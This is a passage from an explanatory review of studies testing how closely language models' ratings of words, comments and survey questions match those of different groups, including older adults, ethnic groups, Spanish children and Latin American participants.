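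Other teams have tried to predict each annotator's answers. If age strongly shaped people's sense of irony, knowing an annotator's age should make this easier. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report on a competition that included all nine languages of MultiPICo. The two best systems either did not use the annotators' demographic traits or gained only slightly from them. Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, describe the winner, a version of Google's Gemma 3 with further training. It got 28.9% of the labels wrong with the annotators' traits and 29.5% without them. Cutting the examples of each person's earlier labels from about 16 to one raised the error to 30.5%. Those examples were therefore more useful than age, gender, nationality and other traits combined. In Italian, according to *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language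 Models in Italian* (2025), only one of four models improved when the prompt included the annotator's age or gender.

From the Italian exchanges, Balestrucci and colleagues took 200 replies that most of the original annotators had labelled ironic, and asked six people trained in linguistics which rhetorical figure conveyed the irony. The options were analogy, hyperbole, euphemism, rhetorical question, context shift, false assertion, oxymoron and "other". Two of the six came from each of Generations X, Y and Z. Even these experts often disagreed. Their agreement averaged .20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was .43 for rhetorical questions, which usually have a question mark, but only .08 for oxymorons.

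The polarization index was 31% above its random value when the team grouped the experts by generation, and 6% below it when they grouped them by gender. The first figure is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because six people can be divided into three pairs in only 15 ways. Even if the real generations gave the highest index of all 15, this would happen by luck one time in 15.

The team then trained four small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) on a separate set of ironic Italian tweets and compared the models' answers with each group's most common answer.

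| Model | F1, Generation X | F1, Generation Y | F1, Generation Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | .215 | .160 | .138 |
| Minerva-7B | .260 | .166 | .167 |
| LLaMAntino-3-8B | .193 | .204 | .241 |
| Ministral-8B | .202 | .218 | .182 |

Of the four models, Llama and Minerva matched the oldest generation best, and LLaMAntino the youngest. Ministral's best match was with the women, at .261. With two people per generation and scores this low, the differences could easily reflect the habits of individual annotators, and naming a rhetorical figure is a different task from recognising irony. Still, the results do not show a consistent closer match with younger annotators.

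## Age, education and other traits among adults

GPT-3.5's irony labels are weak evidence about age because few of the annotators were over 42. Other studies, often with more older participants, have compared models' default answers with adults' judgments of everyday behaviour, offensive comments, workplace emails and political questions. Some found that models agreed less with older adults, but this depends on the task, the model and the method. Differences in agreement by education and ethnicity are somewhat more consistent. None of these studies asked people to rate single words, so they are only indirect evidence about word norms.

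### Two studies from 2023

For *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) collected 16,299 judgments from 1,096 people in 87 countries through LabintheWild, a website where volunteers take part in experiments to learn how their answers compare with other people's. Some volunteers rated the social acceptability of 300 situations, such as telling a woman what to do. Others judged whether each of 300 short texts was hate speech. The team averaged the ratings within each demographic group and correlated the averages with the output of several models, including GPT-4.

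They concluded that the models agree most with Western, White, college-educated and younger people. GPT-4's judgments of social acceptability correlated at .70 with those of White volunteers, .63 with Asian, .57 with Black and .54 with Latino volunteers. The correlation was .69 with college-educated people and .59 with those who had not reached high school. It was .70 with people aged 20 to 30 and .60 with those aged 60 to 70.

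The younger group also supplied twenty times as many ratings as the older one, so attenuation could explain the difference. Santy and colleagues did not correct for this, but their figures allow a rough check. They report Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how well raters agree with one another. It was .44 to .51 in these age groups and can stand in for the reliability of a single rating. The last column below shows the correlation each group would have if GPT-4 truly agreed with it as much as with people aged 20 to 30. The calculation assumes that volunteers got situations at random.

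| Age | Ratings | Correlation with GPT-4 | Correlation expected from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 3,360 | .69 | .70 |
| 20–30 | 4,066 | .70 | .70 |
| 30–40 | 870 | .61 | .64 |
| 40–50 | 655 | .63 | .59 |
| 50–60 | 308 | .60 | .57 |
| 60–70 | 204 | .60 | .55 |

The expected correlations fall with age slightly more than the actual ones do, so noise could account for the whole age gap. Noise could account for only part of the gaps by ethnicity. The same calculation gives an expected correlation of .60 for both Black and Latino volunteers, but the actual correlations are .57 for Black volunteers and .54 for Latino volunteers.

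The hate speech data include too few older volunteers to draw conclusions about them. The correlation with GPT-4 was negative for the 19 ratings from people in their sixties and .85 for the 24 ratings from people in their seventies.

Opinion polls have much less of this problem because thousands of people answer them. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US polls by the Pew Research Center and compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with 60 groups of Americans. They compared the full spread of answers instead of averages:

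score = 1 − *d* / (*N* − 1)

*N* is the number of options, and *d* is the average distance the model's probability has to move along the scale to match the group's answers. Suppose 60% of a group choose the first of four options and 40% choose the second, while the model puts all its probability on the first. Then 40% of the probability has to move one step, so *d* is .4 and the score is 1 − .4/3 = .87.

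All nine models poorly matched people aged 65 or over, widowed people (many of whom are also old), and people who often attend religious services.

Which income and political groups a model most resembled depended on its training. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were closer to people with low incomes and moderate views. OpenAI's models that were trained further on human feedback were closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. The gaps were small, though. Ada, a base model, scored .833 with people earning under $30,000 and .807 with those earning $100,000 or more. For text-davinci-003, which had further training, the scores were .692 and .708. Its gap between liberals (.721) and very conservative people (.661) was larger, but only about a fifth of a step on a four-option question.

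These scores also depend on how divided a group is. Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. A model like this scores lower with a group that is split than with one that mostly agrees, even if it picks each group's most common answer. A low score for older people therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model gives young people's answers. Every one of the 60 groups matched the US public as a whole better than any of the nine models did.

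### Age in surveys of values

In *The Generation Gap*, Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024) focused on age. They asked six models, including GPT-3.5 and several small open models, questions from the World Values Survey, which about 94,000 people around the world had answered. The questions fell into thirteen categories, such as religious values, trust in organisations, and happiness and well-being. Because the models' answers changed with the wording, the team averaged the results over eight versions of each prompt.

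For each category of question, researchers condensed the answers into three numbers and measured the distance between the model and each of six age bands, from 18–24 to 65 and over. They then ranked the bands from closest to furthest and calculated how steeply the rank rose with age. In the US and China, the models were closer to younger people in most categories, though not on happiness and well-being. The pattern was weaker in Ethiopia and Nigeria.

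The ranks show which age band is closest to the model but not by how much. The slope would be 1, the highest possible, whether the distances to the six bands were 2.00, 2.01, 2.02, 2.03, 2.04 and 2.05 or 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. A model can also be closest to young people while being far from every age group. If it answers 10 on a ten-point question, and the average is 5.2 among the young and 4.8 among the old, it counts as closer to the young although it is nearly five points away from them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen, and suspect that training on human preferences makes models' answers more extreme.

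A much larger comparison with newer models found no consistent lean towards the young. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten commercial models with 50,116 people aged 15 or over who took part in the European Social Survey in 29 European countries and Israel. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Medium 3.5. They selected 47 questions on values and opinions, asked each model every question 20 times in English, and used its most common answer. They left out eight questions that at least one model never answered.

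For each question, a person's agreement with a model is 1 minus the distance between their answers divided by the number of options. Averaged over the ten models, agreement was lowest with the youngest and oldest generations and higher with those in between. But whether a model agreed more with young or old people depended mainly on the model.

Other traits showed clearer patterns. Agreement was higher with people who had more education, higher incomes or white-collar jobs, and lower with religious people, especially Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. The table converts some of these gaps into points on a five-option question.

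| Comparison | Gap in agreement | Points on a five-option question |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | .010 | .05 |
| People who feel most and least comfortable on their household income | .039 | .19 |
| Protestants and Muslims | .051 | .26 |
| Sweden and Bulgaria | .090 | .45 |
| Models with the highest and lowest overall agreement | .164 | .82 |

The choice of model affects agreement more than any of the group differences do, but high agreement doesn't always mean that a model represents people well. The two models with the highest overall scores, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, tended to choose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer. This tendency may also have affected some of the gaps between groups, because some groups give more extreme answers than others, but Wightman and colleagues found that it did not explain their main results.

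The ranking of groups could also depend on which questions the survey includes. Some asked about gay rights and gender equality, and most of the models either supported equal rights on these or gave no answer. The team suggests that this could explain much of the gap by religion, and perhaps the small gap between women and men.

The value surveys conflict on age, possibly because Liu and colleagues tested older models, used a different survey and ranked the age groups, while Wightman and colleagues measured the size of the gaps. No study has run both sets of models on the same questions with the same method, so it is not clear which difference matters most. But current models do not all lean toward young people's values overall.

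### Offensiveness and politeness

Rating a comment's offensiveness resembles rating a word more closely than answering a political question does. Most of the evidence comes from one dataset, POPQUORN, which Pei (2023) describes in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* It contains 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people, chosen to represent the US population by sex, age and race. Of these people, 262 rated 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness and 506 rated 3,718 emails for politeness, both on five-point scales. Each comment has about nine ratings and each email about seven.

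In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) measured how far the ratings of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were from each individual rater's, so groups with more raters had no advantage. For offensiveness, the distance grew by .01 points for each year of the rater's age, or about .4 points between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old. Because the paper rounds to two decimals, that difference could be anywhere from .2 to .6 points. For politeness, the distance did not change with age.

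Mehrotra and colleagues found a similar difference with GPT-5.2. The model's estimates of each age group's average offensiveness rating differed from the real averages by 14 percentage points for people aged 18 to 34, 18 for those aged 35 to 49 and 28 for those aged 50 or over. Ratings of a comment mocking women's studies degrees show how this could happen. Annotators under 30 gave it the highest rating for offensiveness, while most of those aged 50 or over gave it the lowest, although one person in their early fifties also gave it the highest.

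For politeness, the errors were 4, 7 and 11 points. This seems to contradict Schäfer and colleagues' findings, but only about 5% of the 1,000 politeness ratings came from people aged 50 or over, so that group's average is uncertain.

Occhipinti and colleagues found that the direction of the age difference depends on a model's training. They used the ratings of offensiveness and politeness from POPQUORN and added ratings of how intimate tweets were. Base models were generally closest to the oldest raters, who were in their sixties, while most instruction-trained models were closest to the youngest. The pattern also varied by task. The result for instruction-trained models is more relevant to simulated norms, because researchers almost always use such models to produce them. The result for base models is a partial exception to the finding of Santurkar and colleagues that every model, including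 base models, did poorly with people aged 65 or over. Opinion polls and ratings of short texts may give different results.

For offensiveness, several recent models agree less with older adults. But these three studies used the same raters for this task, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate samples. People aged 50 or over gave 37% of the ratings that Schäfer and colleagues sampled. If everyone rated about the same number of comments, that is roughly 100 people, all of them American.

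The same collection is the main evidence on ethnicity. Sun, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested nine models in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* and found that the models' ratings were generally closer to the averages of White raters than to those of Black or Asian raters. Noise could exaggerate the gap between the models and Black raters, because Black raters supplied only about one in eight of the offensiveness ratings.

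It is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though. The gap also appears in Schäfer and colleagues' analysis of individual ratings, where both models were .19 to .22 points further from Black raters on offensiveness and .14 to .15 points further on politeness. They found no significant difference for Asian or Hispanic raters. Occhipinti and colleagues compared the models' answers with each group's full spread of ratings, using a score much like the one for the opinion polls. Their instruction-trained models scored .047 lower with Black than with White raters, equivalent to moving 19% of the probability by one point on the scale. The groups stayed in the same order for these models when the team matched the number of raters.

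The results for education were more mixed. Across the combined tasks, all 23 models in that study were closest to raters with a college degree, but the instruction-trained models' results varied by task. Schäfer and colleagues found a large gap for politeness, with raters who hadn't finished high school .34 to .57 points further from the models than more educated raters. But this group supplied only 76 of the 11,151 ratings, and there was no such gap for offensiveness.

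Models resembled men and women about equally. Most of the models that Sun and colleagues tested were slightly closer to women on politeness, but Schäfer and colleagues found no significant difference on either task, and the average gaps in the study by Occhipinti and colleagues were below .01.

### Disagreement within groups

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) reached a much more reassuring conclusion in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, finding that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern when researchers use models to label text. They tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash on POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness ratings, the hate-speech texts from *NLPositionality* and a set of Wikipedia comments. They checked whether the model's label exactly matched each individual human label, but they did not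 test age.

The estimated probability that a model agreed with a rater was between .46 and .55 for every group. The gaps between groups also changed direction from one collection to another. The models tended to agree more with White raters on offensiveness and politeness, but less on the hate-speech texts. The level of disagreement among people about a text predicted the models' agreement with a rater far better than any of the rater's traits did.

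This conflicts with the other studies less than it seems. On POPQUORN, Brown and colleagues also found higher agreement with White raters, so the disagreement is mostly about whether the gap is large enough to matter. They combined all non-White raters into one group, which would hide part of a gap that mainly affects Black raters. Their measure also treats a rating one point off the same as one four points off, whereas the other studies took the size of the difference into account.

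The reversal on hate speech is also less surprising given the original results. Santy and colleagues had found that GPT-4's correlations on that task were almost the same with White (.38), Asian (.39) and Black (.37) volunteers, even though the White averages came from many more ratings. The gap by ethnicity therefore seems to depend on the task.

People within a group often disagree with one another more than the groups differ on average. In one example from Occhipinti and colleagues, four men and four women rated the offensiveness of a Reddit comment about abortion laws. The men gave it 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the women gave it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups averaged 2.5, but the women's ratings varied more.

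Across all the offensiveness ratings, men's and women's averages differed by only about .01 points, which helps explain why the models showed no gender gap. Black raters' average was about .28 points higher than White raters', so a model could be closer to one group than the other.

In the European survey, Wightman and colleagues tried to predict each person's agreement with a model from their country and fifteen other traits, including generation, education, income and religion. Together, these explained between 28% and 43% of the variation, depending on the model, so most of the variation was between people with similar backgrounds. Country alone explained at least as much as the other fifteen traits combined. Schäfer and colleagues also found that raters' traits explained little of the distance between their ratings and the models'.

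Small differences between groups can still matter for norms, because a norm is an average. If people's ratings typically differ from their group's average by one point, the average of 25 ratings for a single word has a standard error of 1/√25 = .2 points. That is about as large as the gap between Black and White raters in their distance from the models, so a difference of that size on one word could easily be chance. Averaging over several hundred words removes most of the random error but leaves any consistent difference between the groups.

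## Children's ratings of emotional words

Martínez and colleagues found that GPT-4o's valence and arousal ratings of Spanish words correlated less with those of 7- to 13-year-olds than with those of adults in Spain. But adults in Spain also rate these words differently from children, and this difference accounts for most of the gap in valence. For arousal, the youngest children's ratings barely correlate with GPT-4o's or with those in the largest adult norm, and children may not understand the question as adults do.

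### How the children rated the words

The ratings come from the SANDchild dataset. Sabater, Guasch and colleagues (2020), in *Spanish affective normative data for 1,406 words rated by children and adolescents*, asked 1,276 children at schools in the Madrid region to rate words for valence and arousal. Earlier sets of child ratings covered between 81 and 720 words, often with few raters. For example, 20 children rated 90 German words for *The Berlin Affective Word List for Children (kidBAWL)*.

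Sabater and colleagues took their words from adult norms and kept only those that people usually learn before age 7. Each child typically got two printed questionnaires of 70 or 71 words and rated every word for both properties on a 9-point scale illustrated with drawn figures. The seven-year-olds did this in two sessions of about 40 minutes, and the older children in one session of about an hour.

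Valence was fairly easy to explain to the children. They chose a number from 1 to 4 for a word they disliked, 5 for a word that gave them no feeling, and 6 to 9 for a word they liked. The examples were "cauliflower" for a disliked word, "stone" for a neutral one and "grandmother" for a liked one.

For arousal, the instructions compared feelings to the volume of music, from 1 (not very activated) to 9 (very activated). "Sport" was an example of an activating word and "massage" of a relaxing one. The instructions also explained that someone who dislikes cauliflower might feel very activated by the word, so a high rating did not have to mean a pleasant feeling.

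The team removed 21 children who had given the same answer to at least 90% of the words in a questionnaire. Every word still had at least 25 ratings per property from each age group.

| Age | Children | Reliability, valence | Reliability, arousal | Mean valence | Mean arousal | Words rated positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 350 | .89 | .76 | 5.70 | 5.38 | 522 |
| 9 | 318 | .94 | .80 | 5.85 | 5.40 | 627 |
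| 11 | 297 | .95 | .83 | 5.76 | 5.27 | 564 |
| 13 | 311 | .94 | .85 | 5.52 | 4.88 | 404 |

These reliabilities are high, though slightly below the .97 for valence and .88 for arousal in one set of Spanish adult norms. They depend on averaging many children's ratings of each word, because individual children's ratings are noisy. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a single seven-year-old's ratings have a reliability of about .22 for valence and .10 for arousal. With ten seven-year-olds per word instead of 28, the arousal averages would have a reliability of about .5.

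Thirteen-year-olds gave lower valence and arousal ratings than younger children. They also rated fewer words as positive and more as neutral, while the number of negative words stayed between 167 and 197 at every age. Children of different ages still ranked the words similarly by valence. The valence ratings of 7- and 13-year-olds correlated .82, or .90 after correction for noise. For arousal, the correlation was .54, or .67 after correction.

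### GPT-4o and adults compared with the children

Martínez and colleagues published the correlations between all the Spanish norms, as well as GPT-4o's correlation with each of them. Adult ratings can therefore serve as a human baseline, though the paper does not use them this way. The best choice is the norm that Stadthagen-González and colleagues collected from Spanish students and published in 2017. Its 14,031 words include nearly all those in SANDchild, so the students can be compared with the children on almost the same words as GPT-4o.

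| Children's age | Valence, GPT-4o | Valence, largest adult norm | Arousal, GPT-4o | Arousal, largest adult norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | .73 | .79 | −.04 | −.14 |
| 9 | .77 | .84 | .18 | .05 |
| 11 | .80 | .88 | .32 | .18 |
| 13 | .81 | .89 | .37 | .24 |

GPT-4o's correlations with four sets of adult norms from Spain were .83 to .95 for valence and .76 to .84 for arousal. It agreed less with children's ratings, especially those of younger children. But the adult norm also agreed less with younger children than with older ones.

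#### Valence

The adult norm, like GPT-4o, correlates less with children's ratings than with adults', so most of the drop is not specific to the model. The adult norm correlated .95 with another set of Spanish adult ratings, by Guasch and colleagues, but .79 with the seven-year-olds' ratings, a drop of .16. GPT-4o correlated .90 with those adult ratings and .73 with the seven-year-olds', a drop of .17. With the 13-year-olds, the drops were .06 for the adult norm and .09 for GPT-4o. These figures are approximate because the adult ratings cover a different list of words from SANDchild.

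Another way to check this is to suppose that GPT-4o's ratings are simply adult ratings plus errors, and that these errors have nothing to do with how children differ from adults. Its correlation with children should then be roughly its correlation with adults multiplied by the correlation between adults and children. Martínez and colleagues did not publish GPT-4o's agreement with adults on just the SANDchild words, but .90 is a reasonable guess. From youngest to oldest, the expected correlations would be

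.90 × .79 = .71, .90 × .84 = .76, .90 × .88 = .79 and .90 × .89 = .80.

The actual correlations are .73, .77, .80 and .81. Noise in the adult norm makes the expected figures a few hundredths too low, but there is little sign that GPT-4o's ratings fail to capture anything about children's ratings that adults' ratings do capture.

Sabater and colleagues compared the Spanish children's ratings with those of French children of the same ages, using 474 words that appear in both studies. The correlations for valence were .74, .76, .82 and .81, almost identical to GPT-4o's. A correlation of .73 is therefore not unusually low for seven-year-olds' ratings. But translation and the choice of words also affect the French figures, so they don't show that GPT-4o predicts Spanish children's ratings as well as a French child does.

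Noise in the children's ratings explains little of the age trend. After correcting for it, the correlations are .77, .79, .82 and .84, and the difference between the youngest and oldest children shrinks only from .08 to .06.

A gap of .06 to .08 between GPT-4o and the adult norm remains at every age. If a researcher needed valence ratings from Spanish children but could not collect them, existing adult ratings would rank the words more accurately than GPT-4o's default answers. Neither would necessarily match the overall level of the children's ratings, since younger children rate more words as positive.

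#### Arousal

GPT-4o's arousal ratings were unrelated to the seven-year-olds' ratings and only weakly related to the 13-year-olds'. Noise in the ratings cannot explain this, because even after correcting for noise, the correlation with the 13-year-olds would be only about .40.

The largest adult norm correlated even less with the children's ratings. Its correlation with the seven-year-olds' ratings was slightly negative, so words that adults found exciting tended to get slightly lower arousal ratings from these children. GPT-4o's correlations with the children's ratings were .10 to .14 higher at every age, which is too large a difference to be due to chance with nearly 1,400 words.

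However, three smaller sets of adult norms from Spain give a different picture.

| Ratings compared with the children's | Shared words | Age 7 | Age 9 | Age 11 | Age 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,406 | −.04 | .18 | .32 | .37 |
| Stadthagen-González and colleagues | 1,374 | −.14 | .05 | .18 | .24 |
| Guasch and colleagues | 359 | .03 | .29 | .49 | .58 |
| Redondo and colleagues | 395 | .08 | .26 | .40 | .51 |
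| Hinojosa and colleagues | 196 | .30 | .50 | .60 | .64 |

All three smaller norms match the children's ratings more closely than GPT-4o's ratings do, but these comparisons cover far fewer words. Two of the norms, by Redondo and by Hinojosa and colleagues, contain many strongly positive and negative words. Martínez and colleagues note that children and adults agree more about words with very high or very low arousal, so these two lists probably overstate agreement for ordinary vocabulary.

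These results therefore don't show that GPT-4o's ratings are generally closer to children's than adults' ratings are. A fair test would correlate GPT-4o's ratings with the children's on the same 196, 359 and 395 words, which anyone could do because both sets of ratings are public.

### Whether children understand arousal as adults do

Adults usually give high arousal ratings to both very pleasant and very unpleasant words, and low ratings to neutral ones. Plotted against valence, their arousal ratings form a U shape. The seven-year-olds' ratings came much closer to a straight line, with pleasant words high in arousal and unpleasant words low.

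| Age | Variation in arousal that a straight line explains | Variation that a U-shaped curve explains |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 62% | 66% |
| 9 | 35% | 55% |
| 11 | 16% | 50% |
| 13 | 15% | 49% |

The difference is mainly in the negative words. Sabater and colleagues found 56 negative words that the older groups rated above 5 for arousal on average, but that the seven-year-olds rated below 5. These included the words for "kill", "horror", "suffocate" and "fire". The largest difference was for "fail", perhaps because seven-year-olds have not yet taken exams. The team suggests that young children have too little experience of what these words describe to find them activating.

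But the children may instead have misunderstood the scale. A seven-year-old asked how "activated" a word makes them feel might answer how much they like it. Sabater and colleagues had noticed beforehand that children who rated valence first gave negative words low arousal ratings, apparently because they carried over their earlier answers. Children who rated arousal first had rated negative words as highly arousing, so the team put arousal first. The seven-year-olds in the final dataset still gave many negative words low arousal ratings.

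Research on how children think about emotions is compatible with both explanations. Woodard, Zettersten and Pollak (2021), in *The representation of emotion knowledge across development*, asked 106 children aged 3 to 6 and 40 adults to arrange pictures of faces on a screen, placing people who felt the same kind of thing close together. This avoided emotion words and rating scales, which young children may not understand. The children relied especially on valence to organise the faces, and how much they relied on it changed with age. *Computational Models of Readers' Apperceptive Mass* cites work by Nook and colleagues in which people's understanding of emotions shifted from valence alone to both valence and arousal between the ages of 6 and 25. If seven-year-olds hardly use arousal to tell emotions apart, they may find arousal hard to rate, or they may feel it differently.

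The Spanish children's average arousal ratings were fairly reliable and correlated .56 to .63 with those of French children of the same ages, so the children were not answering at random. Their ratings were much closer to the French children's than to those in the largest Spanish adult norm, although the words were not the same. Some of the agreement between the two groups of children may be about valence rather than arousal, particularly among the youngest.

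The instructions could also have contributed. The 13-year-olds' ratings already followed a U shape, but they correlated .54 with the seven-year-olds' and only .24 with the largest adult norm. If growing up were the only cause, we would expect the 13-year-olds' ratings to be closer to the adults'. All four groups of children got the same explanation, which used the volume of music, whereas GPT-4o was prompted to rate how calm or excited a word makes a person feel. Researchers could test how much the instructions matter by giving the children's version to adults.

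GPT-4o's prompt also favoured the adult pattern. Its examples of the highest arousal included the Spanish words for "murder" and "rape", so it presented extremely negative words as exciting. The seven-year-olds differed most from older raters on this point. Martínez and colleagues leave open whether other instructions or further training could produce ratings closer to children's.

Arousal ratings are disputed even for adults. *Crowdsourced and AI-generated age-of-acquisition (AoA) norms for vocabulary in print* cites Smith and colleagues, who questioned the value of arousal ratings for words because ratings based on different definitions of arousal correlate poorly. The low correlations with children's arousal ratings are therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o misjudges children's feelings. The evidence is better for valence, because the question is clearer and children of all ages rate it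 reliably, but the gap is much smaller.

The evidence also covers only one model and children from one region. *CLEM* (Belmon, Noyer-Martin and Jhean-Larose, 2024) brings together seven sets of children's ratings in French, English, German, Spanish and Chinese, which makes other comparisons possible. Valence ratings correlated highly between the sets, so the Spanish valence results may well hold for children who speak other languages.

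### Valence calculated from children's and adults' texts

Three other studies seem relevant to whether language models can represent children, but they make different comparisons. A German study compared children's ratings with calculated valence scores that did not come from a chatbot. Two English studies used chatbot models but compared the models' ratings mainly with adults' memories or judgments.

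In the German study, Hugentobler, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Child's play*, tested whether texts written for children give better estimates of children's valence ratings than texts for adults. They used a word's typical neighbours in a large collection of texts to represent it as a list of numbers, or vector. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. The team then compared each word with 60 clearly positive and 60 clearly negative example words:

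valence = average similarity to the positive examples − average similarity to the negative examples

Seventy-one children, with an average age of 12.5, provided usable ratings of 535 words. The team also varied who had rated the example words and which vocabulary those words came from. The table gives the correlations with the children's ratings, corrected for noise.

| Source of the example words | Vectors from children's texts | Vectors from adult texts |
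|---|---|---|
| Children's ratings of children's vocabulary | .41 | .68 |
| Adults' ratings of children's vocabulary | .52 | .59 |
| Adults' ratings of a wider vocabulary | .53 | .71 |

Adult texts gave better estimates of the children's ratings in every comparison, and the best combination used nothing specific to children. Its estimates correlated at .74 with adults' ratings, only slightly more than with the children's.

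The adult collection contained about 85 billion words and the children's collection only 7.8 million, so the adult vectors' better results do not show that adult texts reflect children's feelings better than children's books do. Children's vocabulary also contains few extremely negative words, which makes it hard to find good negative examples. When Hugentobler and colleagues removed the most negative words from the adult list, the best correlation fell from .71 to .44.

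The team also checked the estimates against how quickly children recognised the words. Children responded faster to very positive words than to average ones (about 726 milliseconds versus 786), but no faster to negative words. Estimates based on adult texts and the wider adult vocabulary reproduced this pattern best, and they also best fit the response times of younger children, in grades 2 and 4.

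A system that learns mainly from adult language can therefore produce useful valence estimates for older children. In this study, children's and adults' own ratings correlated .94 after correction, so the method had few differences between the groups to miss. The choice of words probably also raised the correlations, because the team deliberately included the 180 most positive and 180 most negative words from an adult-rated list of children's vocabulary, and such a wide range tends to have that effect. The team did not collect ratings from seven-year-olds or test arousal, where SANDchild differs most from adult norms.

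### Estimates of when people learn words

A word's age of acquisition is the age at which people typically learn it. Most age-of-acquisition norms come from adults who try to remember when they learned each word. A correlation between a model's estimates and these norms therefore shows that the estimates are similar to adults' recollections, but it does not directly show whether the estimates reflect what children know.

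For *Crowdsourced and AI-generated age-of-acquisition (AoA) norms for vocabulary in print*, Green, Kong and colleagues collected about 790,000 estimates from US adults (average age 37 to 38) of when they could first read and write 11,074 English words. They then gave GPT-4o almost the same instructions. Its estimates correlated .67 with the adults' for reading and .70 for writing across the 9,937 words compared. They also correlated .73 with an older norm, in which adults had estimated when they first understood each word in speech.

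The new adult estimates were not yet online, so GPT-4o could not have learned them in training. This is an advantage over the Spanish comparison, where Martínez and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-4o had seen the older human ratings.

A correlation of about .7 still allows large errors on individual words. GPT-4o's reading ages were about one year higher on average than the adults' estimates, and for most words they ranged from about two years lower to four years higher. Green and colleagues therefore advise against using GPT-4o's estimates to test children or make clinical decisions about them.

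Adults' recollections of when they learned a word can also be wrong for children today. After further training on 2,000 adult estimates, a newer model, GPT-4.1, estimated that people learn "app" at age 10, while adults in the older norm had said 18. That norm dates from 2012, when most adults had grown up before apps existed, so the model may be closer to the truth for current children. But the model also estimated age 10 for "colicky", which the adults had put at 15, and there is no obvious reason to believe the model in that case.

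Direct tests of children would help settle such cases. Dale and O'Rourke began testing pupils in US schools in the 1960s, asking them to choose each word's correct meaning from four options. They assigned a word to a school grade once about 67 to 80% of pupils in that grade knew it. Their results correlate about .76 with adults' recollections, so adults remember the general order fairly well. But Green and colleagues left these results out of their comparison with GPT-4o because including them would have reduced the number of shared words.

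GPT-4o's estimates were higher, on average, for words in harder school texts. This is useful for choosing reading material, but it measures how difficult the texts are, not what children know.

Further training does not solve this problem if the training data come from adults. Green and colleagues cite work on Spanish by Sendín and colleagues in which training GPT-4o on 2,000 words raised its correlation with adults' estimates from .75 to .85. That is as high as the correlation between different human studies, but it shows only that the model became better at predicting adults' estimates.

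### Adults' ratings of words that children learn early

Hagihara and Miyazawa (2026), in *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?*, studied 695 English words that young children learn early, such as "milk" and "peekaboo". They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 to rate the words on 21 properties. All the human ratings came from adults, including those for child body–object interaction, which is how easily a child can physically interact with something. "Fire", for example, gets a low rating because adults consider it dangerous for children.

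All four models' ratings correlated above .82 with adults' ratings for concreteness and for how easily a word calls up a mental image. For arousal, every model's correlation was below .45, much lower than the .74 that Martínez and colleagues cite for GPT-4 on nearly 14,000 English words.

No child rated arousal in this study, so the low arousal correlation isn't more evidence that models match children's arousal ratings poorly. It may have more to do with the method. Hagihara and Miyazawa gave the models all 695 words in one prompt, so earlier answers could influence later ones, although the team shuffled the order and averaged ten runs. Early vocabulary may also cover a narrower range of arousal, which would lower the correlation.

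The team used data about children only at a later step. It used parents' reports of which words their children could say to calculate the age at which half of children would produce each word. It then checked whether the models' ratings were related to this age in the same way as adults' ratings. For concreteness, the correlations were similar, at −.29 for adults' ratings and −.24 for GPT-4o's, so children tended to say concrete words earlier.

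The adults' arousal ratings were almost uncorrelated with the age at which children said the words (−.03). The correlation was −.25 for GPT-4o's ratings and +.25 for GPT-4o-mini's. A researcher who relied on GPT-4o would conclude that children learn exciting words earlier, and one who relied on GPT-4o-mini would conclude that they learn them later.

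## Participants outside Europe

Language models resemble some populations more than others, but the divide is not between Europe and the rest of the world. The claim that they agree less with participants outside Europe comes from the same Spanish word study as the claim about children. In that study, GPT-4o's valence ratings correlated less with those of Colombian students than with those of any group of adults in Spain, but they matched an Argentinian sample about as well as the Spanish ones. In larger studies of values in dozens of countries, the populations that models resemble most include those of the United States, Australia and Uruguay.

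### Colombian and Argentinian ratings of Spanish words

Two of the human norms that Martínez and colleagues used came from Latin America. Marín-Gutiérrez and Correales had students in Colombia rate the valence of 1,917 words. Sarli and Justel had students and other adults in Argentina rate 1,034 words on all four properties. The table gives GPT-4o's correlations with these two norms and the range of its correlations with norms from adults in Spain.

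| Raters | Valence | Arousal | Concreteness | Familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | .81 | no ratings | no ratings | no ratings |
| Argentina | .91 | .76 | .87 | .69 |
| Spain | .83 to .95 | .76 to .84 | .63 to .81 | .67 to .88 |

The Colombian correlation is only .02 below the lowest Spanish one, which comes from the largest Spanish norm. That norm covers ordinary vocabulary, while two of the other three favour strongly emotional words, which tends to raise correlations. Nearly all the Colombian words (1,858) are also in the largest Spanish norm, but Martínez and colleagues did not publish GPT-4o's correlation with the Spanish ratings for just those words, so it is unclear how much of the difference between Colombia and Spain comes from the choice of words. They also don't say how many Colombians rated each word, so noise in the ratings could have lowered the correlation too.

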